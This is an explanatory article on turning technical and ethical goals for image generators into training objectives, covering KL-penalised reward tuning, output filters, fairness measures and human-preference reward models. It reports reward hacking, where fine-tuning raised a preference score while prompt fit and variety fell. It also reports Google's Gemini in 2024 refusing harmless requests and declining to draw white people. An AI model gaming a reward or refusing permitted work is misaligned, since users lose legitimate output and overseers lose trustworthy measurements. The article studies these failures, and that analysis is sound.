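# Formal alignment objectives for image generators: combining technical and ethical goals

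## How an image generator is trained and what an objective does

An image generator is a computer model that produces pictures from a written request, called a prompt. Aligning an image generator means changing it, or the software around it, so that its pictures come closer to what users ask for and to what other people can accept. Developers do this with an objective, a mathematical quantity that training or generation is designed to raise or lower. People usually state the goals behind an objective in ordinary words: the pictures should be faithful to the prompt, pleasant to look at, harmless, and fair to the people in them. An optimiser can't work directly with these words, so someone has to replace them with a score, a limit, a proportion or a written rule. Choosing that replacement is partly an engineering problem and partly an ethical decision.

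Many of the methods for aligning image generators come from work on chatbots, whose developers faced the problem earlier. Liu, Shao and colleagues counted papers on Google Scholar in January 2026 for an update to their 2024 survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*. Of the alignment studies they compared, 93.5% dealt with language models and 6.5% with diffusion models, the family that includes most image generators.

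### From noise to a picture

Mathematically, an image generator is a probability distribution $p(x \mid c)$, which gives the probability of each possible image $x$ for a prompt $c$. Two people who type "a doctor at work" get different pictures because each picture is a separate draw from this distribution. Alignment tries to change the distribution itself. One ugly picture may be bad luck, but a steady run of them shows that the distribution makes ugly pictures likely.

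A diffusion model reaches its distribution by a detour through noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the method could produce high-quality images, and their recipe is short. Take a real image $x_0$. Pick a step number $t$ between 1 and 1,000 at random, draw some random noise $\varepsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

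The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ looks like the original with a faint grain and $x_{1000}$ looks like television static. A neural network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and predicts the noise $\varepsilon$. Training lowers the squared error of that prediction, $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, averaged over many images, steps and draws of noise.

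Generation works in reverse. The program starts from pure static and applies the network 1,000 times, each time removing a little of the predicted noise and (except at the last step) adding a little fresh randomness, until a clean picture remains. The 2020 network took no prompt. In later systems, the prompt is a further input to the network and steers the denoising toward images that match it (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). Many recent generators use a closely related method, flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction between noise and image, but the difference hardly matters for what follows.

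### What pretraining leaves out

The training loss involves only real images and noise. Up to a weighting of the steps, lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to its training images. Pretraining therefore optimises for resemblance to the training data.

Even the choice of training objective reflects somebody's taste. Ho and colleagues got a better statistical fit when they trained on the strict probability bound, but they chose to drop the bound's weighting, which gave better pictures. Their score for distance from real images (lower is better) was 3.17 without the weighting and 13.51 with it.

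Resemblance to a large set of internet images is a poor measure of what anyone wants from a particular request. Lamba and colleagues list the usual faults as wrong colours, wrong numbers of objects, unrequested explicit or violent images, stereotypes and blur. Several of these count as successes by the standard of pretraining. If the training images show a profession mostly as one sex, a model that does the same has fitted its data well. Other things users want are not described in the data. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of file size. People rarely include it in captions, so no wording of the prompt will reliably produce a small file.

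### Reward minus a charge for drift

The usual remedy is to add a second quantity, a reward $r(x, c)$, which is a number given to an image and its prompt, with higher meaning better by some standard. Black and colleagues tried several rewards, including the size of the file after compression and an aesthetic score from a predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings. For a third, a vision-language model (a model that takes in pictures and produces text) described the generated image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Often the reward comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict people's choices.

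Suppose training simply maximised the average reward. The best possible generator would then put all its probability on whichever image scored highest, and every user with the same prompt would get the same picture, along with whatever flaw in the scoring had put it on top. So developers usually add a charge for moving away from the reference model, the image generator as it was before alignment. The resulting template runs through most of the field:

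$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[\,r(x,c)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over images drawn from the new model, of $\log\big(p(x \mid c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model assigns more probability to images that the reference model would seldom produce. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

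This problem has an exact solution, which Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, call the familiar exponential tilt:

$$p^{*}(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal distribution $p^{*}$ gives each image its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, we write out the KL term and collect the logarithms, which turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^{*})$. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) has a version of this proof for β = 1. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^{*}$, so $p^{*}$ is the only distribution that maximizes the objective.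 This solution is much older than image generators, and physicists know it as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), it holds whenever the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is finite, which is always true if rewards have an upper limit.

Suppose a prompt yields two kinds of image, equally likely under the reference model, and the better kind gets a reward of 1 and the worse kind 0. With β = 1, the weights are $0.5 \times e^{1}$ and $0.5 \times e^{0}$, and after rescaling the better kind has a share of $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. A larger share would raise the average reward, but it would raise the KL penalty by more. At 100%, the average reward is 1 and the penalty is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which leaves 0.31. At 73%, the reward is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.11, which leaves 0.62. At 50%, the reward is 0.50 and there is no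 penalty, which leaves 0.50. If β falls to 0.2, the same drift from the reference model incurs one fifth of the penalty, and the better kind's share rises to 99.3%.

The starting share matters as much as the reward, as the same arithmetic shows for a kind of image that the reference model seldom or never produces:

| Share of the better kind under the reference model | Share after alignment, β = 1 | Share after alignment, β = 0.2 |
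|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The objective therefore depends on the reference model as well as the reward. The reward multiplies the proportions that the reference model learned from the internet, so no reward can introduce an image whose original probability was zero. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Readers therefore can't interpret "β = 0.2" without knowing the scale of the reward.

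Updating the reference model can also loosen the penalty, even if β stays the same. Some training methods repeatedly replace the reference model with the latest version of the generator, and *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that the tilt can then accumulate. In the example, five full rounds at β = 1, each starting from the result of the last, multiply the odds by $e^5$. The better kind ends at 99.3%, the same as after one round at β = 0.2.

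Real training approximates the formula. Nobody can compute the probability that a diffusion model gives to a finished image, so training replaces the KL term with something computable, typically the squared difference between the new and old networks' predictions at intermediate steps. Passaro and colleagues object that this penalizes changes in those steps even when the finished images would be the same. They added a term that measures the generated images themselves, and on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an openly available generator, they got up to 29% more variety than KL-tuned baselines at the same reward. Some of the sameness that people blame on rewards therefore seems to come from how the penalty for drift is implemented. Black and colleagues left the KL term out of their objective, so the template is common but not universal.

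### Where an objective can act

Developers can intervene in four places, and the formula for $p^{*}$ is a convenient map of them.

Developers can change the training data, and therefore $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, before any reward exists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes filtering the data to reduce personal information and exclude harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors.

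Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its distribution moves towards $p^{*}$. The method of Black and colleagues treats each noise-removal step as an action and gives a reward only when the picture is complete. The program generates a batch of pictures, scores them, and adjusts the network to make the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. This works because each step is sampled from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate, whereas the probability of the finished picture is impractical to calculate.

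They can leave the network unchanged and steer the sampling instead. The simplest method in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) is to draw many images from the reference model, weight each by the exponential of its reward, and pick among them according to the weights. (Lu's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value there means a weaker penalty.) With enough draws this gives $p^{*}$ exactly, but many draws are needed when the wanted images are rare. If one image in a hundred is of the wanted kind, ten draws will include one less than 10% of the time, and weighting can't help if none was drawn. Classifier-free guidance, a very common method that needs less computation, computes each step with and without the prompt and then exaggerates the difference. Lu notes that this often makes images fit the prompt better but moves them farther from the base distribution,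 and that with any exaggeration the result no longer matches the exact tilt.

Last, developers can put filters around the generator. A filter that rejects an image sets its probability to zero, as if its reward were minus infinity. OpenAI checks each request with a language model before generation starts, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures with a second model, and checks the output before the user sees it. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the larger of the two 2.5 models gave a harmless picture in 77.0% of cases, the filters blocked 21.9%, and forbidden images got through in 1.09%. The rate for the previous version was 1.64%, a difference OpenAI does not consider statistically significant. The filters stopped 89.1% of attempts at sexual content but only 11.9% of attempts at hateful content, because most of the hateful prompts produced a harmless picture anyway.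 These figures come from OpenAI's own automated tests on deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a successor, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

### When a goal is technically feasible

Whether a goal can become an objective at all comes down to three tests.

1. Measurement: some procedure takes an image, or a set of images, and returns a number that tracks the goal.
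2. Optimisation: training, sampling or filtering can move that number in the wanted direction, and the number still tracks the goal once it has moved.
3. Cost: the computing, the paid human judgement, the delay and the loss of other qualities are bearable.

A computer can measure file size exactly, and Black and colleagues could optimise it even though it has no usable gradient (no signal for how to alter each pixel to improve the score). Prompt-matching is measured less reliably when a vision-language model is used, because a detail the model leaves out of its description adds nothing to the score, however well the generator has drawn it.

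Goals tend to fail the second half of the optimisation test. In *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, Ou, Si and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, to raise a score that predicts human preference. Their highest-scoring variant raised the score from 0.237 to 0.282, but a separate measure of fit to the prompt fell from 0.272 to 0.262, and the variety among pictures made from the same prompt fell by a third. A milder variant kept the fit to the prompt but still lost about a sixth of the variety. Ou and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, their term for a score rising in ways its designers did not intend. The broader term is over-optimisation, which means raising a measured score past the point where it still tracks what people wanted.

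The computing resources an objective needs depend heavily on where it acts. Liu and colleagues rate reinforcement learning on a reward as demanding in computing and memory, and steering at sampling time as easy to set up but slower for every image. Training is getting faster, and Passaro and colleagues report runs 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method. The extra work per image is harder to avoid. The Next Web reports an unaudited OpenAI figure of more than 3 billion images a week, or roughly 5,000 every second. Human judges can supply examples to train a reward model, but they cannot review every image at that pace, and drawing ten candidates to keep the best one would mean generating more than 30 billion images a week.

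## Why the goals are hard to state precisely

To measure a goal, someone must first be able to say what the number should track. This is easy for file size but hard for whether a picture of a doctor is fair, respectful or harmless, and better engineering removes only part of the difficulty. There are five separate obstacles, so a developer who gets past one still faces the rest.

### A prompt leaves most of the picture open

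The prompt "a person, photorealistic" specifies a human being and a photographic look, but not the person's age, sex, skin colour, clothes or surroundings. A finished picture has to show something for nearly all of these. Twenty unspecified yes-or-no details allow more than a million different pictures ($2^{20}$), and a goal of faithfulness to the prompt cannot rank them because they are all faithful.

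Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, measured what two commercial generators supply in such a case. He sent four short prompts, 400 times each, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software then guessed the sex and race of the main face in each of the 3,200 pictures. For both generators it classified about 96% of the faces as white. On sex the two went opposite ways:

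| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Most English speakers would treat these four phrases as interchangeable. The software's guesses are only a proxy for how people would see the faces, but classification errors could hardly explain a drop from 99% to 28%. Midjourney, another commercial generator, shows a smaller effect of the same kind. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a test in which Midjourney drew a man in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead. That test had only 67 pictures for each style of prompt.

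Generators also add qualities that nobody mentioned. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 generators prompts that named a demographic group, a sex and a job but didn't refer to looks. American raters then scored a sample of the faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. Faces from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures to compare averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. A user who asks for a retail worker therefore tends to get an unusually good-looking one, and we can't tell from the request whether that is a fault.

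### The right choice reverses with context

A rule to always vary the people in generated images would be wrong for some prompts, and so would a rule never to vary them. Showing a varied set of people is reasonable for the prompt "a doctor", but it falsifies the history for "Vikings landing on a beach in the ninth century".

The reward $r(x,c)$ depends on the prompt $c$ as well as the image $x$, so it can represent goals that vary with the prompt, but it is hard to specify what the reward should be in each case. Every pope so far has been a man, so "a pope" seems to call for a man, but "a pope in the year 2300" and "an actress playing the pope" do not. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, and applying any general rule requires inferring from a few words whether the user wants history, fiction or a stock photograph.

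Google ran into this problem in February 2024. Early that month, it had enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate pictures of people, using a generator called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users who asked for historical figures were posting pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini apparently refused to draw white people at all (Gizmodo, 2024). The pictures spread widely, and *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

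Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He said that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators and to suit users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, he wrote, probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for. He said that the tuning to show a range of people did not allow for cases that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, he said, and refused harmless requests because it misread them as sensitive.

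This account shows both the openness of prompts and the reversal with context. "Football players" leaves ethnicity open, so Google added a preference for variety. That preference also affected prompts whose wording already determined ethnicity. The refusals were a separate error, and weaker tuning for variety might not have fixed them. Raghavan's post doesn't explain how the tuning worked, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the fault lay in the training data, the fine-tuning or a step that altered users' prompts.

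Other developers have had trouble with the same adjustment. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared five generators on plain prompts for occupations and on prompts that also asked for diversity. With the added request, DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI generator, drew only women as chief executives and software engineers, and Grok-2 drew few or no white people in several occupations, so the results were one-sided in a new direction rather than varied. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested two newer systems, GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4, on 25 prompts from course materials. Pictures of groups were generally diverse, while pictures of one person showed mostly light-skinned men, even though the number of people in a picture is a poor guide to whether variety is appropriate.

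### "Fair", "harmful" and "respectful" are contested

Even if everyone agrees that pictures of pilots should be fair to women, a generator can be almost as unfair as possible by one measure and nearly accurate by another. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses two measures. The stereotype score is the distance of the male share from 50%, and the amplification gap is the difference between the share of women in the pictures and their share of the American workforce in that occupation. One version of Stable Diffusion drew men in 98% of its pictures of pilots, which gives a stereotype score of 48 out of a possible 50. But the amplification gap is only 7 points, because just 9% of American pilots are women.

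The two measures also conflict, and no improvement to the model can bring both to zero for the prompt "a nurse". Women make up 87% of American nurses, so a generator that copied the workforce would have no amplification gap but a stereotype score of 37. A generator that drew as many men as women would have a stereotype score of 0 but a gap of 37 points.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a way to think about such conflicts from the social sciences. They call fairness an unobservable construct, meaning an idea that cannot be measured directly. To measure it, someone has to choose observable quantities and assume how they relate to it. That assumption can be badly wrong. For example, some American healthcare programmes used the cost of past care to identify the patients who most needed care. Black patients had often had less access to care than white patients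 with the same needs, and so had cost less. In one such programme, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish two kinds of disagreement that are easy to confuse. In the first, people share a concept but differ over how to measure it. Gupta and Brown had this problem with "a cleaner", which could mean a janitor or a housekeeper. In American statistics, women make up about 29% of janitors and 89% of housekeepers, so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. More information about what users mean by the word would help resolve this kind of disagreement. In the second, people use the same name for different concepts. For example, one person may think fair pictures mirror the workforce, while another thinks they show women and men equally. More data can't settle that disagreement because it is about values.

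Jacobs and Wallach's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When the two groups' rates of reoffending differ, no such program can satisfy both standards. Much of the debate that followed was about formulas, and Jacobs and Wallach object that this hides a choice between values from the people it affects most.

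People also disagree about what counts as "harmful" or "respectful". Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) argue in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that answering the prompt "the face of a poor person" is a problem in itself, because poverty is not a feature of a face. A charity planning an appeal might well disagree. A developer who scores a refusal as either a success or a failure takes a side in this dispute. If a panel of raters scores it instead, the developer still has to decide whose ratings count.

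Even when people agree on what to measure, the tool they use can measure it inaccurately. Alvero and colleagues also scored their faces with software built to predict human ratings of attractiveness. On average, the software scored faces from three recent commercial generators the same as or lower than real photographs, but human raters still found the generated faces more attractive. A developer who relied on the software would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

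### Some of the facts lie outside the image

The prompt "Press photograph of a flooded high street" could come from a town council preparing a flood-safety leaflet or from someone who wants to start a false rumour. The two cases may have the same prompt and picture and differ only in the caption, the audience and whether people believe the picture shows a real event.

The reward $r(x,c)$ depends only on the picture $x$ and the prompt $c$, so it can't account for what the user intends or whether a real person in the picture consented to it. Suppose that of every 100 people who send the same prompt, 98 want an illustration and 2 want to deceive. The objective has to treat all 100 alike, so the developer can't block the picture for the 2 without also blocking it for the 98. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because its input doesn't include the user's intent. The developer can only estimate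 the average harm and make an ethical decision about how much of it to accept.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar reach a related conclusion about chatbots in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They argue that training a model to behave well protects ordinary users from accidental harm but does little against a determined adversary, who can use or build an unaligned model. They accept that alignment makes casual misuse harder, but they would put the defences where the harm happens, for instance on social media for disinformation. Developers still need an objective, but this argument limits what they should expect it to achieve.

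Some effects appear only after many pictures and fall on people who never used the generator. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 Americans to assess job applicants from written profiles with photographs. Participants who had seen some profiles with AI-generated faces sent 72.5% of the real candidates on to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who had seen only real faces, though the candidates and their qualifications were the same. The experimenters picked very attractive generated faces and used a single job and session, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary output. But the study does show a possible harm that inspecting a single picture would not reveal. *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) surveys the literature and sorts the issues into seven groups. Only some of them, such as bias, might be visible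 in the pictures. Others, such as intellectual property and environmental impact, depend on where the training data came from or how much energy the computers use.

### No default is neutral

A developer who avoids these contentious questions by specifying nothing is still making a choice, because the model's defaults then determine what it depicts. Bianchi and colleagues gave the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion plain prompts such as "a front door" and compared the results with images they had requested "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". The plain prompts produced images closest to the North American ones for 99 of 100 front doors, 96 of 100 kitchens and all 100 backyards, although most of the world's homes are outside North America.

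In their main study, they took ten descriptions of people, such as "an attractive person" and "a poor person", and ten occupations, and generated 100 faces for each without mentioning race or sex. "A thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces. To estimate race and sex in the faces generated for occupations, they used CLIP, the network that Stable Diffusion used to relate words to pictures. They averaged CLIP's representations of photographs of people who had stated their own race and sex, and gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. This method classified 99% of software developers as white, compared with 56% in the American workforce, and every flight attendant as female, although women are only a slight majority in that occupation. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because the method forces every face into one of three racial groups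 and compares the result with what workers say about themselves, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

Users could not always correct stereotypes in the images by rewording their prompts. Adding "from diverse cultures" made the images of software developers more varied, but the images for "a terrorist" changed little. Most images generated for "a white poor person" still showed people with dark skin, sometimes with blue eyes.

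These results are old, but defaults have not become neutral since. Gupta and Brown compared four successive versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found that the share of men was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%. Women are 48% of American scientists, yet made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. Balestri's 96% for white faces comes from commercial systems available in January 2026. By contrast, *BAFIS* (2026) compared several generators with German instead of American labour statistics and found no exaggeration of the difference between the sexes, although white faces still dominated. Whether a generator exaggerates therefore depends partly on which country's statistics are used for comparison.

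*The Technical and Ethical Challenges of Generative Model Alignment* (Schwarting, 2024), an essay published by the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, illustrates the mechanism with a simple case. If 80% of the doctors in the training images are white, then, other things being equal, about 80% of the doctors in the generated images will be white. The formula for $p^{*}$ in the previous section shows how alignment affects this proportion. If the reward doesn't depend on race or on anything correlated with race, both groups get the same multiplier and the split stays at 80 to 20. If pictures of white doctors happen to score just 0.1 higher, and β is 0.1, their odds rise from 4 to 1 to almost 11 to 1 and their share rises to 92%, even if nobody intended it.

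But other things are seldom equal. Google's and OpenAI's generators produced opposite genders for the prompt "a human being", and the balance of women and men in their web training data is unlikely to have differed that much. Fine-tuning and other adjustments probably explain some of the difference. A default therefore results from both the training data and many later decisions, some of them unrelated to fairness, which makes it even less neutral than Schwarting's example suggests.

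### Whether fairness has to become a number

Schwarting concludes that "at some point, a quantitative decision must be made" about what fairness means, even if the decision is contentious, because otherwise the training data will determine it. He cites the Gemini affair as a clumsy attempt to correct for the data, and adds that some other companies make no serious attempt. His premise is sound, because a generator that draws a million doctors will draw them in some demographic proportion whether or not the developer measures it.

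The conclusion is less secure, because developers can change an outcome without first agreeing on a number to measure it. For example, the program could ask the user whom the picture should show, someone with authority could rule on disputed kinds of request, and people whom the pictures misrepresent could complain and get a correction. Jacobs and Wallach give reasons to take this approach seriously. On some accounts, fairness depends on just procedures, which a score that compares groups doesn't measure. They discuss four accounts of equal opportunity from the philosopher Richard Arneson and think such scores might capture one or two at most. They also hold that nobody should use a measurement where its consequences would compromise values people wish to uphold.

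They prefer that people report their own race and gender, and they warn of harm when software infers these from appearance. This warning applies directly to image generators. A generated person has no identity to report, so any measure of the fairness of such pictures must rely on a guess from appearance, whether by software or by a human rater. The guess can't wrong the person in the picture, who doesn't exist, but it still requires a list of categories and an idea of what each one looks like, which can also introduce stereotypes.

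Procedures are hard to apply at scale. When a service makes thousands of pictures a second, many users will ignore a question about whom to show, so the program needs a default for them, and any default shows groups of people in some proportion. Google's response in 2024 was partly procedural. It switched the feature off and promised extensive testing before bringing it back, but someone still had to decide which test results were good enough. Schwarting is therefore largely right that a number is unavoidable for open prompts such as "a doctor", and a fair procedure is best understood as a way of choosing that number.

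The number need not be an optimisation target, though. Balestri's 99.2% can serve as a warning to check the pictures for problems, and a figure that nobody optimises is less exposed to over-optimisation. The argument from defaults covers only proportions. It gives no reason to think that respect for a poor person, or the honest use of a picture of a flood, must also become a number. In those cases a developer may do better to write a rule in words or ask people to judge the pictures one at a time.

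## Learning a score from people's choices between images

People who can't define a good picture can usually pick the better of two. Developers rely on this when they can't write a goal as a formula. They train a reward model on people's choices, and it can then score every picture the image generator produces during training.

People look at several images generated from the same prompt and either choose the best one or rank them all. Developers then fit a reward model that gives the chosen images higher scores than the rejected ones, and fine-tune the generator to raise the score, usually with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. *SPROUT* (2026) describes this kind of tuning as a standard approach for image generators, and adds that the comparisons can come from existing reward models or automatic checks instead of people.

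### From choices to a score

Most of these projects turn choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that people prefer image $x_A$ to image $x_B$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(x_A \succ x_B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_A,c)-r(x_B,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

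Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ over all recorded choices, where the gap is the chosen image's score minus the rejected image's score. If image A scores 1 point higher than image B, the loss is 0.31 for a rater who chooses A and 1.31 for a rater who chooses B. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85. Developers can use rankings in the same way by splitting them into pairs. A ranking of nine images gives 36 pairs.

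A reward model fitted this way uses only the difference between two images' scores to predict which one people will choose, so no score marks an image as acceptable. If both images for a prompt are cruel, people still choose one of them. People always compare images for the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt changes no prediction. Their choices therefore contain no information about whether the generator should have answered the prompt at all.

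The formula also puts all the images for a prompt on one scale. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the formula implies that 88% prefer A to C. Real groups may not be this consistent, especially when people disagree about what makes a picture good.

### What researchers asked the raters

Raters decide what "better" means, because the formula doesn't define it. They rely partly on their own taste and partly on the instructions they receive, so the wording of the question is part of the objective.

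For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to rate each picture from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. The annotators also ticked boxes for specific problems, then ranked the four to nine pictures made for each prompt. Fidelity meant that things had their proper form, so a unicorn should have one horn. The instructions defined a harmless picture as one that would not cause physical, psychological or social harm, and their examples of harmful pictures included ones that denigrate a group. When these criteria conflicted, annotators were to put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt in most cases. A picture that matched the prompt much better could still win if it fell only slightly short on the other two and avoided sensitive areas. Nudity was acceptable when the prompt called for art, but not when the picture showed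 real people. Each of these rules is an ethical decision, and the score combines them into a single number.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) let users judge pictures by their own criteria. Visitors to a web app typed a prompt, got two pictures, and either picked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The researchers blocked prompts containing phrases from a list of unsuitable language and banned users who generated unsuitable pictures. Concern about harm therefore affected which pictures entered the dataset, but nobody had to judge how harmful a picture was.

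The Human Preference Score, or HPS, began with about 25,000 choices by users of the chat service Discord. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired annotators and asked them to rank pictures by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". The annotators were to consider the match to the prompt mainly when pictures had similar visual quality. For a prompt requesting a cat with two horns, for example, they were told to rank a clean picture of a cat with elf ears instead of horns above a blurred and distorted one. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) asked about aesthetics, match to the prompt and coherence. They accepted only annotators who agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

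| Source and score | Who chose | Main criteria | Treatment of harm | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, ImageReward | Hired annotators | Fidelity, harmlessness, match to prompt | Raters judged it | 136,892 |
| Kirstain and colleagues, PickScore | Users, on their own prompts | Left to the user | Filtering only | 583,747 for training |
| Wu and colleagues, HPS v2 | Hired annotators | Visual quality, then match to prompt | Filtering only | 798,090 |
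| Ma and colleagues, HPSv3 | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | Aesthetics, match to prompt, coherence | Not a criterion | 1.17 million |

Of these four projects, only ImageReward asked annotators about harmlessness. Annotators could flag pictures that demeaned people because of their race, religion or sex, but they flagged none, so the reward model had no clear examples from which to learn that such pictures are bad. Filtering spares raters from seeing harmful pictures, but it causes a similar problem. If the generator later produces a harmful picture, the reward model has to score something unlike the pictures it learned from.

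Newer datasets contain more specific judgements. In *DyCoRM* (2026), annotators compare two images on criteria written for the prompt before giving an overall preference. *HPSv3++* (2026) collects separate judgements on two dimensions, one of which is how well the image matches the prompt, so an attractive image that lacks a requested object can still lose on prompt match.

The fitted models and human judges both predict people's choices only moderately well. ImageReward gave the higher score to the image annotators chose in 65.1% of test comparisons, while annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time. PickScore, the model trained on Pick-a-Pic, predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. On the same measure, random guessing scored 56.8% and human experts scored 68.0%. The experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers,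 were at a slight disadvantage because they didn't know what the user had in mind.

Accuracy also depends on which images are in the test. Ma and colleagues found that PickScore predicted 79.8% of the choices in the HPS v2 data but only 65.6% in their own, which included newer generators and high-quality photographs. Developers who improve a generator may therefore need new comparisons to keep measuring it.

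### Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

Developers who have a reward model still have to change the generator. *Disentangling to Re-couple* (2026) sorts the methods for doing this into reinforcement learning, backpropagating the reward through the generator, and training directly on the comparisons.

Reinforcement learning needs nothing from the reward except a number, as in the method of Black and colleagues, which makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. Many recent versions use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from language models. The program makes a group of pictures for one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the pictures receive "advantages" of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then raises an objective that *Talk2Move* (2026)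 writes out over $G$ pictures and $T$ denoising steps. In its simplest form it is the average of

$$\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,a_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the advantage of picture $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its step $t$ under the updated network divided by the probability under the network that made the picture. If δ is 0.2, making a step of a good picture more probable stops increasing the objective once the step is 1.2 times as probable as before, which discourages large updates. Every step of a picture gets the same advantage, even if only one step caused a fault, so training needs many pictures to average out the errors.

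Flow-matching generators usually sample with no randomness after the initial noise, so there are no step probabilities to adjust. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) explains that Flow-GRPO addresses this by replacing the deterministic process with an equivalent random one whose steps have probabilities.

### Backpropagation through the sampler

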